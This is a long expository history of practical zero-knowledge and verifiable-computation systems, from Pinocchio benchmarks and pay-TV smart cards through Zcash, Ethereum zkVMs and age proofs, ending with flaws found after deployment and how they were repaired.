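Pinocchio, a system from Microsoft Research and IBM, implemented quadratic programs. Its paper and the theory paper shared three authors, and both appeared at conferences in May 2013. A proof was 288 bytes long, whatever the computation, and checking it typically took about 10 milliseconds.

Programmers could write the computation in a subset of the C programming language, and a compiler translated it into a circuit of gates. Circuits have no loops, so the compiler wrote out every repetition in full, and the number of repetitions had to be fixed in advance. The memory location each instruction would use also had to be known in advance. The compiler supported whole numbers but not fractions.

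Some programs translate into circuits with little overhead. Multiplying two 110 by 110 matrices took 1,343,100 multiplication gates, slightly more than the 1,331,000 multiplications in the schoolbook method. Comparing two numbers adds more overhead, because the circuit has to split them into binary digits. For a program that searches for a small image inside a larger one, evaluating the circuit alone took 18 milliseconds, while the original program took 0.4.

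Parno and colleagues ran seven applications on one core of a laptop. The checking times below are for a verifier that holds the secret values from the setup.

| Task | Ordinary run | Check | Setup | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 110 by 110 grids | 15.5 ms | 15.4 ms | 299 s | 1,128 s |
| Evaluate a large polynomial in five variables | 12.9 ms | 11.1 ms | 127 s | 712 s |
| Find a small image in a larger one | 0.4 ms | 10.1 ms | 67 s | 144 s |

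Checking a result was faster than running the computation normally for three of the seven applications, and only at large sizes. Each check of the polynomial saved 1.8 milliseconds, so the verifier needed about 70,000 runs to recover the setup time. The prover took twelve minutes on a task that normally takes 12.9 milliseconds, about 55,000 times as long.

The 10-millisecond figure also excludes the time for reading long inputs. A verifier without the secret values took 882 milliseconds to check the grid multiplication, which has 36,301 inputs and outputs. In the 2016 version of the paper, Parno and colleagues give the verification time as a fixed 10 milliseconds plus 0.4 to 15 microseconds for each input or output.

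Another group avoided the restrictions on C with TinyRAM, a system whose circuit imitated a simple processor and could therefore run any C program. The circuits were orders of magnitude larger, which limited TinyRAM to very short runs.

### Seven systems on the same task

Research groups had published results for different tasks on different machines, so Walfish and Blumberg compared the systems using their own group's reimplementations. They ran these on identical hardware, with the prover on one machine and the verifier on another, and averaged three runs. The main task was multiplying two 128 by 128 grids of 64-bit numbers, which took an ordinary program 3.5 milliseconds with rounded arithmetic and 103 milliseconds with full precision.

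The table lists six of the seven systems. Ginger is a successor to the 2011 prototype, and Zaatar combines the same group's commitment method with quadratic programs.

| System | Time per check | Runs needed to repay the setup |
|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 10 ms | Thousands |
| TinyRAM (extrapolated) | 10 ms | 265 million |
| Thaler's 2013 refinement | 12 ms | No setup |
| Ginger | 14 ms | 980,000 |
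| Zaatar | 26 ms | Thousands |
| Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler | 36 ms | No setup |

The figures in the last column apply only if the alternative is the 103-millisecond program. If rounded arithmetic is good enough, the ordinary program is faster than every check in the table, and no number of runs makes up for the setup time. At larger sizes, verifying would take less time than multiplying, because the verifier's work grows with the number of entries and the work of multiplying grows faster.

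The choice of baseline also affects the result for Pinocchio. Its developers' own ordinary program took about seven times as long per multiplication as the 3.5-millisecond program, although the two processors had almost the same clock speed. Pinocchio's narrow advantage on 110 by 110 grids would have disappeared against the faster program. Walfish and Blumberg make the same complaint about several systems, including their own group's, saying that those that beat local execution "choose very expensive baselines".

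Freivalds's 1977 method can check matrix multiplication without any of these systems, and would take about 49,000 multiplications here, or roughly 2.4 milliseconds at the full-precision rate. Every system could express the task efficiently, which made it useful for comparison but also means the results overstate how well the systems would have done on programs with many comparisons and branches.

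For the prover, Walfish and Blumberg report an overhead of several orders of magnitude in most systems and call it "terrible".

### What the trillionfold speedups measure

Walfish and Blumberg note that papers in this field often reported speedups by "a factor of a trillion". These speedups were relative to a direct implementation of the old theory, which nobody had ever run. Vu and colleagues estimated that checking a matrix multiplication that way would take hundreds of trillions of years of computing. Parno and colleagues likewise used models to calculate how much computation most older schemes would need, because the schemes were too slow to measure.

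Even a trillionfold speedup would only shorten the original hundred trillion years to a hundred years. Setty, McPherson and colleagues (2012) reported a reduction of 20 orders of magnitude for a later system, which would shorten the same period to about half a minute. Pinocchio's prover was 19 to 60 times faster than that of Ginger, an earlier prototype fast enough to run, but it was still tens of thousands of times slower than an ordinary program.

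The huge factors show that most of the improvement came from better mathematics, since better hardware could not account for them. They also help explain the timing. The 2011 prototype came 26 years after the first interactive proofs and 19 years after Kilian's argument, but only four years after the paper by Ishai and colleagues that it was based on. The theory of quadratic programs and a working system that used them appeared at the same time.

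Lack of effort may have added to the earlier delay. Parno and colleagues write that the older protocols seemed so impractical that "no one bothered to implement" them. But anyone who tried earlier would first have had to invent new theory.

### How the forecasts turned out

Walfish and Blumberg published their survey in 2015, and a longer version had been available since 2013. They called the systems they surveyed toys, which their measurements supported, but expected real applications within a few years. The forecast was correct. Zcash launched in 2016, and its original proofs were based on the Pinocchio system, according to eid-privacy's reference page *Pinocchio*.

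They were less accurate about where the applications would appear. They thought the general-purpose systems were perfectly suited to large cloud computations that repeat one operation on many pieces of data. Performance was still a few orders of magnitude short, but they thought this gap "might be bridged in a few years". Anonymous versions of Bitcoin, which reached users first, appeared in a single sentence as a speculative application, although they cited two existing designs.

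The prover's extra work made the cloud a difficult market. Parno and colleagues cite an estimate that cloud computing costs a small company about a sixtieth as much as running its own machines. A customer could therefore accept a prover that does up to 60 times the normal work, but Pinocchio's polynomial example exceeded that limit by a factor of about 900. In 2017, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, by Wahby, Ji, Blumberg, Walfish and others, pointed out that earlier calculations of when outsourcing is worthwhile had generally ignored the prover's extra work.

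In *A wishlist for verifiable computation*, a talk to theorists, Walfish had already warned that "implementation does not imply deployability". The systems ran out of memory at about 10 million gates, roughly enough to multiply two 215 by 215 matrices by the schoolbook method, and setup took 10 to 30 minutes. Walfish asked for both the prover and the setup to become a thousand times more efficient, which he thought would take theoretical breakthroughs. In the meantime, he advised looking for uses in which people could tolerate a prover that needed so much computation.

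Walfish gave Zerocash, the research design behind Zcash, as one example, remarking that "the whole point of bitcoin is to make people spend CPU cycles". Private payments avoid most of the problems that the benchmarks exposed. Each payment requires the same fairly small computation, so a single setup can serve every user. The verifier cannot redo the computation because the sender's data is secret, so checking does not need to be faster than an ordinary run. Secrecy also added almost no time. In Pinocchio's polynomial example, making the proof zero-knowledge added 0.3 seconds to twelve minutes.

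## Proof systems in use: smart cards, cryptocurrencies and identity wallets

In 1990, a satellite broadcaster was encrypting films with a system whose smart cards ran Fiat and Shamir's identification protocol. Office networks and security chips adopted similar protocols before anyone could prove general computations efficiently enough for a product. Accounts of proof systems in practice usually begin later, with Zcash in 2016.

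### Television cards and network logins

In 1988 News Corporation was preparing to launch satellite television in Britain and wanted to protect its signal. According to ISRAEL21c's *The Israeli algorithm inside your satellite box*, it approached Adi Shamir and set up a company, News Datacom, with him. *Sky TV turns 35* (Forrester, 2024) reports that Sky began broadcasting in 1989 and fully encrypted its film channel on 5 February 1990. Forrester does not name the encryption system, but News Datacom's later chief executive recalled that Sky asked the company to encrypt its films around 1990.

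The system, VideoCrypt, kept its secrets in the smart card. The decoder held only public numbers because a viewer could open it at home, so it needed a way to recognise a genuine card without knowing the card's secret. Cohen and Hashkes's patent on the design, *System for controlling access to broadcast transmissions*, gives a Fiat-Shamir proof as the preferred method.

Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* sets out the messages. For an example with small numbers, suppose all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 77. The card's secret is 10, and its public number is 23, the remainder left by 10² = 100.

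1. The card sends its public number, 23.
2. It picks a random number, say 5, and sends the square, 25.
3. The decoder sends a challenge, either 0 or 1.
4. If the challenge is 0, the card answers 5, and the decoder checks that 5² is 25. If the challenge is 1, the card answers 5 × 10 = 50. The decoder checks that 50² and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder, which is 36.

A counterfeit card without the secret can prepare for either challenge but not both, so it fails half the time. The real divisor had 512 bits, and working out the secret from the public number would have required the divisor's prime factors.

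The implementation was much weaker than the protocol. First-generation decoders did not reject a card that failed the test. They also had no memory to check that the card used a new random number each time, so a pirate card could store one square with both of its answers and replay them. Dividing one answer by the other even reveals the secret (50 / 5 = 10). *Re* (jmcc, 1995), a message to a cryptography mailing list, reports that replaying recorded answers worked "perfectly". By then hackers had also extracted the full contents of VideoCrypt cards, which made any test of authenticity pointless.

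The best date for the first product is therefore 1990, four years after Fiat and Shamir's paper, although the proof gave little protection. ISRAEL21c reports that 3.8 million set-top boxes used the company's access systems by 1995. If most of those boxes ran the test, 1995 is a reasonable date for routine use in pay television, but the figure alone does not show how many did.

Office networks came next. In 1988 Louis Guillou and Jean-Jacques Quisquater published a variant of the Fiat-Shamir protocol that needed only one round and little memory but required longer calculations. *Understanding the Role of Identification and Authentication in NetWare 4* (Lee and Israel, 1994) describes how Novell built a version of it into its network software. A user typed a password once, and the workstation then proved the user's identity to each additional server in the background. Those servers learned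 nothing that would let them impersonate the user. Novell's description dates from October 1994, so the gap between protocol and product was at most six years.

### Signatures and security chips

An identification proof can be turned into a digital signature by having a hash function choose the challenge instead of the verifier. In Claus Schnorr's 1989 identification protocol, for example, a user whose secret is 3 publishes 2³ = 8. To prove they know the secret, the user picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The verifier sends a challenge, say 5, and the user answers 4 + 5 × 3 = 19. The verifier checks that 2¹⁹ equals 16 × 8⁵. In practice, the arithmetic keeps only remainders, and the numbers are so large that nobody knows how to recover the secret from the published value.

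To sign a message, the user computes the challenge by hashing the message together with the first number sent. Changing the message would change the challenge, so nobody can reuse the signature on another message. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, added Ed25519, a signature scheme of this family, in version 6.5. The release notes (Miller, 2014, *Announce*) are dated 30 January 2014, 25 years after Schnorr's protocol. Other products may have used the family earlier, so 25 years is an upper limit on the delay.

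The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores a computer's keys and can authenticate the machine to others, needed a more elaborate proof. With ordinary signatures, anyone who received two from the same chip could tell that they came from the same computer. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) introduced a way to prove that a chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, adopted it around the time the paper was published, 19 years after the first paper on zero knowledge.

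Camenisch, Chen and colleagues report in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that manufacturers put the protocol into "millions of chips". A later version of the specification has a Schnorr proof at its core. Intel built a related scheme, EPID, into its processors and claims on its *Secure Device ID* page that EPID is used in "billions of devices". These figures count devices that contain the schemes, so they give little indication of how often any program asked for a proof.

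Deployed proof systems can also fall out of use. Intel left EPID out of its newer server processors, explaining that data centre customers had moved to attestation with ordinary signatures, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. On 2 April 2025 Intel shut down the online service that checked EPID proofs for its SGX security feature, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* page. Customers gave up some anonymity, but that matters less for a data centre server than for a personal computer.

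### Private payments

In each of these products, the prover shows that it knows a secret, which takes little computation. Zcash was the first widely known product to depend on a proof about a sizable computation.

Bitcoin payments are public, so anyone can follow a coin from one owner to the next. The Zerocash design, which Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and five colleagues published in 2014, hides this trail. Every new coin appears on a public list in scrambled form. To spend the 57th of a thousand coins, its owner Alice publishes a serial number and a proof that the number belongs to one of the thousand coins, that she knows that coin's secret key, and that the payment creates no extra money. Nobody else learns which coin she spent. If she tries to spend it again, the same serial number appears and the network refuses the payment.

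Zcash launched with this design in October 2016, two years after Zerocash and three years after Pinocchio. Goldreich and colleagues had shown 30 years earlier that such proofs were possible in principle. The launch made the proofs available to users, but Zcash also allows ordinary public payments, so the launch doesn't show that most payments used the proofs.

Cryptography was also easier to change in a new currency, because nobody had yet built anything that depended on it. In 2018 Zcash's developers replaced some of its hash functions and signatures with ones that require far less computation in a proof.

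### Proving batches and blocks

Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. Its validators, computers whose owners have deposited money as a guarantee of good behaviour, each execute every transaction to confirm the result. Because so many computers repeat the same work, a proof can reduce the total computing even when producing it takes much longer than executing the transactions. Suppose 10,000 computers each take one second to execute a batch of transactions, for a total of 10,000 seconds. If one prover takes a thousand times as long as an ordinary run, and each of the 10,000 computers then checks the proof in 10 milliseconds, the total is 1,100 seconds, about a ninth as much.

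Rollups were the first to use this saving in computation. A rollup's operator executes a large batch of transactions on its own machines, then posts a summary of the result to Ethereum with one short proof. Ethereum checks the proof instead of re-executing the batch. Loopring and zkSync both opened such rollups to the public in 2020. People usually call them "ZK" (zero-knowledge) rollups, but they rely on the proof being short and quick to check, and the transactions don't have to be secret.

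The next step is to prove Ethereum's own blocks, so that validators no longer have to execute them. The software that does this, a zkVM, proves that a processor ran a given program correctly, as TinyRAM did for very short runs. A block proof has to cover everything users did in the previous few seconds, including running programs the prover's designers have never seen.

*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) sets out how quickly the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development, wants proofs to be produced. A new block appears every 12 seconds and takes about 1.5 seconds to spread across the network, which leaves roughly 10 seconds for a proof. Provers should meet that limit for 99% of blocks, on equipment that costs no more than $100,000 and draws no more than 10 kilowatts. Gold chose the power limit to suit an ordinary house. If only large data centres could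 produce proofs, a few companies might be able to decide which transactions went through.

*Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) announced in December that the developers had succeeded. It reported that the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, that costs had fallen 45-fold, and that zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware. Kadianakis describes this as nine months of progress since Gold's post, but that post was five months old, so it is unclear when the 60-fold speedup began. Kadianakis also does not explain how the 16-second figure relates to the 10-second one.

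Even so, speed was no longer the main obstacle. Kadianakis set security targets for the end of 2026, because anyone who could forge a block proof could create money from nothing. Timing within each block was also a problem. The Ethereum Foundation's *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* (2026) said that Ethereum's existing rules left only one or two seconds to make a proof. A planned upgrade called Glamsterdam would extend this to between six and nine seconds, still less than Gold's ten seconds.

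Gold had described a way to ship block proofs "in less than a year". Validators would be able to choose software that checked about three proofs from different zkVMs, so that a flaw in one zkVM would not be enough to make them accept an invalid block. Few would do so at first. Once validators with most of the deposited money trusted the proofs, Ethereum could allow larger blocks.

Fifteen months later, the proofs were still being tested. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* reports that by 26 October 2026 Tau Lepton, an engineer at the foundation, had generated more than 36,000 proofs on Sepolia, a test network. The engineer used sixteen graphics cards, eight for each of two versions of Ethereum's software. If both versions proved every block, 36,000 proofs would cover about two and a half days. The engineer advised validators to keep executing blocks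 themselves and not to use the proofs yet in deciding which blocks to accept.

### Proving age with an existing ID

The main use of proof systems outside cryptocurrency is digital identity. A person can show a driving licence to prove to an adult website that they are over 18, but the licence also gives their name and address. A digital licence can reveal one field at a time. The person's visits can still be linked, however, because the site receives the issuer's signature and other codes that may be the same each time.

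A zero-knowledge proof can hide all of that. The phone proves that it holds an ID with a valid signature from a recognised authority, and that the date of birth on the ID is early enough.

The difficulty was that governments sign IDs with algorithms not designed for use inside a proof, as ISRG, an internet security non-profit, explains in *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*. Signature schemes that suit proofs exist, but the government bodies that approve cryptography have not approved them. Even with approval, authorities would need years to replace the licences and passports already in use, while laws that require websites to check age are arriving now.

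Longfellow, a proof system by the Google researchers Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, works with the signatures that governments already use. In slides for an internet standards meeting, Geoghegan, Frigo and shelat (2025), in *libZK*, say that it follows the oldest "recipe" for zero-knowledge proofs, which Michael Ben-Or and six other theorists published in 1988. The recipe turns an interactive proof that may leak information into one that does not:

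1. The prover and the verifier run the interactive proof, but the prover locks each of its messages in a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that it cannot later alter. The verifier can still send its random challenges, because it does not need to read the messages to choose them.
2. The prover then shows, in zero knowledge, that the sealed messages would have convinced the verifier.

Longfellow uses the sum-check protocol for the first step. In the earlier example, the prover would seal the polynomials 4X and 5 + 10Y, then prove that they pass the verifier's checks and agree with the hidden data. For an age proof, the hidden data is the ID, which is also sealed.

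This division of labour keeps the proof practical to compute. The sum-check prover's work grows only in proportion to the computation, so it can handle the awkward arithmetic of a government signature. The zero-knowledge step covers only the verifier's checks, which are few and simple. For that step, Longfellow uses Ligero, whose only cryptographic ingredient is a standard hash function. The designers wanted this partly because future quantum computers could break many other kinds of cryptography.

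In their slides, Geoghegan and colleagues report that a Mac with an M4 processor takes 16.7 milliseconds to prove possession of one signature and 10.3 milliseconds to check the proof. An age proof must also process the contents of the ID, and phones are slower, so these times are a lower limit for what a user would experience. They also report that Google had tested the system on Android and iOS, within limits on memory and processing power.

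Compatibility also helped Longfellow with regulators. The European Union announced in its technical specification for age checks that the next version would include Longfellow as an experimental feature, after a comparison with several alternatives. One advantage it cited was that authorities would not have to change how they issue the proof of age. If a website did not support zero-knowledge proofs, the phone could fall back on the older method. BBS, another family of schemes, offered similar privacy at similar speed, but Geoghegan and colleagues say that the need to support existing IDs and tie each one to a device ruled it out.

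Google published the code on 3 July 2025 so that other companies and European governments could build it into their own wallets (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). On 2 September 2026 it gave the library to the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance, a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe. In *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*, Shelat (2026) described the move as a way to put the code under neutral control. Neither announcement gives the date when a Google Wallet user first proved their age this way or the number of people who have done so. The records support 2025 as the year of the first product but do not show routine use.

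### Outsourced computing

Rollups achieve the aim of the 1991 paper by Babai and colleagues. Ethereum is the trusted checker, and the rollup's operator is the untrusted machine whose computations it checks.

But none of the products above serves the cloud customers that later researchers had in mind. A proof would save such a customer only one run of the computation. With the figures from the example of the 10,000 computers, a single customer would pay for 1,000 seconds of proving to avoid one second of computing.

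Cloud customers also have a cheaper option, hardware attestation, in which a chip in the rented server signs a statement of which program the server is running. The data centre customers who abandoned EPID moved to another version of attestation. It adds little computation, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the signed statement does not rule out a fault in the calculation. A proof would address both weaknesses, but most cloud customers have so far not found the extra assurance worth paying for, and the original purpose remains unfulfilled for them 35 years after the 1991 paper.

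### The lags

Proofs that someone knows a secret reached products within about six years when the protocol suited the available hardware. Proofs about general computations reached products 26 to 37 years after the relevant theory was developed. Most of that time passed before anyone had a prover that was practical to run, and turning a workable design into a product then took one to three years. Block proofs may not follow this pattern, because their users have much more to lose from a flaw.

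| From | To | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fiat and Shamir's identification protocol (1986) | Encrypted films on Sky (1990) | 4 |
| Fiat and Shamir's identification protocol (1986) | News Datacom systems in 3.8 million set-top boxes (1995) | 9 |
| Guillou and Quisquater's protocol (1988) | NetWare 4 logins (by 1994) | At most 6 |
| Schnorr's protocol (1989) | Ed25519 signatures in OpenSSH (2014) | 25 |
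| First paper on zero knowledge (1985) | Anonymous attestation adopted for security chips (by 2004) | At most 19 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP (1986) | Zcash launch (2016) | 30 |
| Pinocchio prototype (2013) | Zcash launch (2016) | 3 |
| Zerocash design (2014) | Zcash launch (2016) | 2 |
| Micali's one-message argument (1994) | First public rollups with proofs (2020) | 26 |
| Recipe of Ben-Or and colleagues (1988) | Longfellow code released for age proofs (2025) | 37 |
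| Frigo and shelat's paper on Longfellow (2024) | Longfellow code released for age proofs (2025) | 1 |
| TinyRAM prototype (2013) | Ethereum validators rely on block proofs | Not reached by October 2026 |
| Babai and colleagues' paper on checking untrusted machines (1991) | Routine proofs for cloud customers | Not reached after 35 |

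## Flaws found after proof systems were deployed

The lags discussed so far end when a product reaches its users. A second lag runs from then until users have good reason to trust the proofs. This second lag has no exact end date, because a system may still contain undiscovered flaws, but it lasts at least until the serious flaws that have been found are repaired.

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers found problems at every layer of these systems, from the published designs down to the cryptography underneath.

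### A mistake in Zcash's original design

On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, was preparing a conference talk for the next day when he noticed a small mathematical mistake that put billions of dollars at risk (Hackett 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed 'Infinite Counterfeit' Cryptocurrency*).

The mistake was in a paper by Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and two colleagues, who had modified Pinocchio to make it faster. Their setup procedure generated values that the prover did not need. The Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) explains that a cheating prover could use these values to turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, and so create unlimited money. Zcash's software left the extra values out, but they appeared in the public transcript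 of the ceremony that produced the setup.

The modified design had no security proof. Its designers relied on Pinocchio's proof and the similarity between the two systems, but Pinocchio did not have the flaw. Bryan Parno, one of Pinocchio's designers, pointed out the missing proof in 2015 and found a different mistake. The Zcash team later tried to write a proof and still missed the flaw. Gabizon found it when he was about to present that work.

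Only four people knew about the flaw in the eight months before the repair. They took down the transcript, pretended that someone had deleted it by accident, and hid the repair in a planned upgrade. The upgrade took effect on 28 October 2018, two years after Zcash's launch, and brought in a proof system by Jens Groth with several independent security proofs. In November the company told two other affected currencies, Horizen and Komodo, to upgrade, without telling them what was wrong. The public learned of the flaw on 5 February 2019.

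### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

Many deployed SNARKs, though not Zcash's first one, use Fiat and Shamir's method. The usual security proof for this method assumes that the hash function is perfectly random. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green, one of Zcash's founding scientists, calls such idealised models "bogus" because they can give people confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

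Theorists already knew that the method can fail with a real hash function, but only for protocols they had designed to fail. In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that it also fails for a standard protocol used in practice. The protocol is based on the layer-by-layer proof that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008.

The problem arises because a real hash function is a program, so a computation can include it and work out the challenges that are supposed to test that computation. For every hash function, Khovratovich and colleagues constructed a circuit for which a prover can get a false result accepted. They also showed how to rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but lets a prover get any output accepted. A security guarantee would therefore have to depend on how the circuit is written as well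 as on what it computes.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, does not expect practical attacks, because the situations are still "highly contrived". This is compatible with the 2025 result, which attacks a standard protocol but requires the attacker to supply a specially built circuit. Zcash's developers choose the circuit before anyone makes a payment, so a user cannot substitute a rigged one. A service that proves programs written by strangers has less protection. The most practical versions of the attack also tailor the circuit to the hash function. Other versions need extremely deep circuits or further assumptions.

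The same step also fails for a more ordinary reason, careless programming. The hash has to cover the claim as well as the prover's messages. If a programmer leaves the claim out, a dishonest prover can change the claim without changing the challenges.

### Security levels that rested on conjectures

Cryptographers measure security in bits. Cheating a system with 100 bits of security takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, so losing 20 bits makes cheating about a million times easier.

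Most of the zkVMs that might one day prove Ethereum's blocks use hash-based SNARKs. Their provers use Reed–Solomon codes, the error-spreading polynomial encoding described earlier. To save work, the verifier tests one random combination of many encoded lists instead of testing each one. This is safe only if a bad list almost always makes the combination bad too. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) describes this property, called a "proximity gap": if enough combinations of two lists are close to valid encodings, both lists are close too.

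The number of places the verifier must read depends on how far from valid a list can be before this property fails. Suppose the encoding is four times as long as the data. Any list matches some valid encoding in at least a quarter of its places, because a polynomial of the permitted degree can pass through that many arbitrary points. Every list therefore differs from its nearest valid encoding in at most 75% of places. Mathematicians had proved the property for differences of up to about 50%, and the conjectures extended it to almost 75%.

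If the conjectures held, a cheating prover would have about a one-in-four chance of escaping detection at each place the verifier read. Reading 50 places would reduce that chance to one in 2¹⁰⁰, or 100 bits of security. At the proven limit, the chance is one in two per place, so 50 places give only 50 bits, and 100 bits require 100 places. This fits Mohnblatt's (2025) estimate in *Proximity Gaps* that moving to proven security doubles the proof length and roughly doubles the checking time, with little effect on the prover.

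In November 2025, three papers disproved the strongest conjectures about Reed–Solomon proximity gaps within a week of each other. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), names four protocols whose SNARKs relied on the conjectures for security and efficiency. The oldest conjecture it disproves comes from a paper presented in 2020. Four of the five people who had proposed another of the conjectures co-wrote the paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, which also set limits on that conjecture.

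The disproofs apply near the 75% limit in the example. Nobody knows whether the property holds in the wide range between there and 50%. Mohnblatt reports that settling the question is as hard as solving a long-standing open problem about recovering messages from noisy encodings.

In December 2025 Kadianakis warned that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80". Mohnblatt estimates that moving to the nearest settings that remain plausible lengthens a proof by at most 2–3%. In the simple calculation above, that corresponds to losing two or three bits out of 100, so the figure of 80 is better read as an illustration than as a measurement of a typical system. However, a designer who accepts only proven security would have to subtract more than 20 bits.

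### The targets for 2026

Kadianakis asked the teams building zkVMs to reach 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 kibibytes, and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 kibibytes. More security usually means longer proofs, so to meet the second target teams had to increase security while shortening proofs. In February, *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the second deadline to early December. By 1 December each team also had to explain in writing why its whole system was sound, since components that are secure separately may not be secure together.

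The zkVM OpenVM reached the first security level early. Sun (2026) announced on 10 February, in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, that release 1.5.0 has 100 bits of provable security. According to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, the company's zkVM no longer depends on the proximity-gap conjectures.

The wider field was still short of 128 provable bits in August. The Ethereum Foundation's verification team wrote in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) that deployed systems target 128 bits but fully achieve this only if the conjectures are true. The foundation's *Track Progress* page, last updated on 2 November, lists three zkVMs without their security levels. These records show that a team met the May security target, but none shows a system with 128 provable bits.

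Better mathematics could also close the gap without lengthening the proofs. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a prize for proving or disproving the remaining conjectures. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the mathematics. In August the foundation opened a contest in which people direct AI agents to raise the proven security of one code towards 128 bits. The proof checker Lean verifies each entry, and later entrants can build on those it accepts.

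### Mistakes in code

A circuit's equations have to rule out every wrong value. If a programmer omits one equation, a dishonest prover can insert a false value and still produce a proof that passes, because the proof covers only the equations in the circuit.

Zcash's Orchard pool, a newer system for private payments, had a flaw of this kind for four years. Its circuit had been missing a constraint since the pool opened in May 2022. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Taylor Hornby, a security engineer hired to look for such flaws, began using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 shortly after its release on 28 May 2026 and found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, Hornby wrote a program that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The developers responded within days with a corrective upgrade, which BlockSec's *Zcash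 Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) dates to 3 June.

A library that runs on a sound proof system can also have flaws. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor, zkao, found a critical bug in an OpenVM library that checks equations used in many SNARKs and digital signatures. The library accepted a helper value from the prover without fully checking it, so a dishonest prover could make a false equation pass. The bug did not affect OpenVM's proving system, and OpenVM's developers fixed the library in release 1.6.0.

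General-purpose AI models had examined the same code earlier in the year and labelled several findings critical or high-severity, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think the models failed because they examined modules separately, while the dangerous mistakes were in how the modules fitted together. Their own tool searched for more than nine and a half hours, and people then confirmed the bug was real.

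Developers have responded partly with formal verification, a computer-checked proof that code meets its specification. The security firm Veridise applied it to Airbender, another zkVM, from February to April 2026. Veridise's *Proving the Absence of Soundness Bugs in ZKsync Airbender* (2026) reports that the firm verified 21 of 26 circuits and found three critical flaws. In July, Zcash opened Ironwood, a formally verified replacement for Orchard, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*.

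### The cryptography underneath

On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation issued a warning about BN254, an elliptic curve used by many SNARKs on Ethereum. In these systems, the curve hides the secret number used in the setup, and anyone who recovered that number could forge proofs.

*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the foundation considers the system vulnerable to attacks from today's computers. The foundation urged users of Tornado Cash, an application that hides where payments come from, to withdraw their funds. It also said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets, which sign payments with a different curve, were safe.

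In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster attack on the type of curve that includes BN254, which reduced estimates of BN254's security from 128 bits to roughly 100. Zcash switched to another curve in its 2018 upgrade. Ethereum had built BN254 into its rules in 2017, and many applications came to depend on it.

No existing machine could come close to completing a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the foundation's warning implies that the real margin is much smaller than the earlier estimate. An attack that took months in a data centre would cost too much to be worthwhile for stealing one person's savings, but an application's users typically share one setup, so recovering its secret once could expose all their deposits.

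AI has also called more general assumptions into question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* cites AI results from 2026, still under review when the paper appeared, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. If the refutation is correct, a further result gives a subexponential algorithm for the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. With the best general method known before, lengthening a key by two bits doubled the attacker's work. With a subexponential algorithm, extra length eventually adds less protection. The result describes long-run growth, so it does not show how much work it would take to break a key of the size now in use.

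Hash-based SNARKs avoid elliptic curves, but many depend on the proximity-gap conjectures. The sum-check protocol of 1989 needs neither elliptic curves nor these conjectures when a live verifier picks the challenges. Designers accepted these assumptions to get short proofs that anyone can check later.

### How long users waited, and what nobody can count

| Layer | Starting point | Flaw found or announced | Repair |
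|---|---|---|---|
| Zcash's first proof system | Launch, October 2016 | March 2018 | October 2018 |
| Fiat and Shamir's method | Publication, 1986 | January 2025, for a standard protocol | No general repair |
| Proximity-gap conjectures | Publication, by 2020 | November 2025 | Under way in 2026 |
| Zcash's Orchard circuit | Launch, May 2022 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| OpenVM library | Unknown | 2026 | Release 1.6.0, by July 2026 |
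| BN254 curve | Built into Ethereum, 2017 | December 2026 | Users told to withdraw funds |

The two Zcash flaws give the clearest measurements of the lag from first use to justified trust, which was at least two years in one case and at least four in the other. Together they left at least one of the currency's private pools open to counterfeiting for about six of its first ten years.

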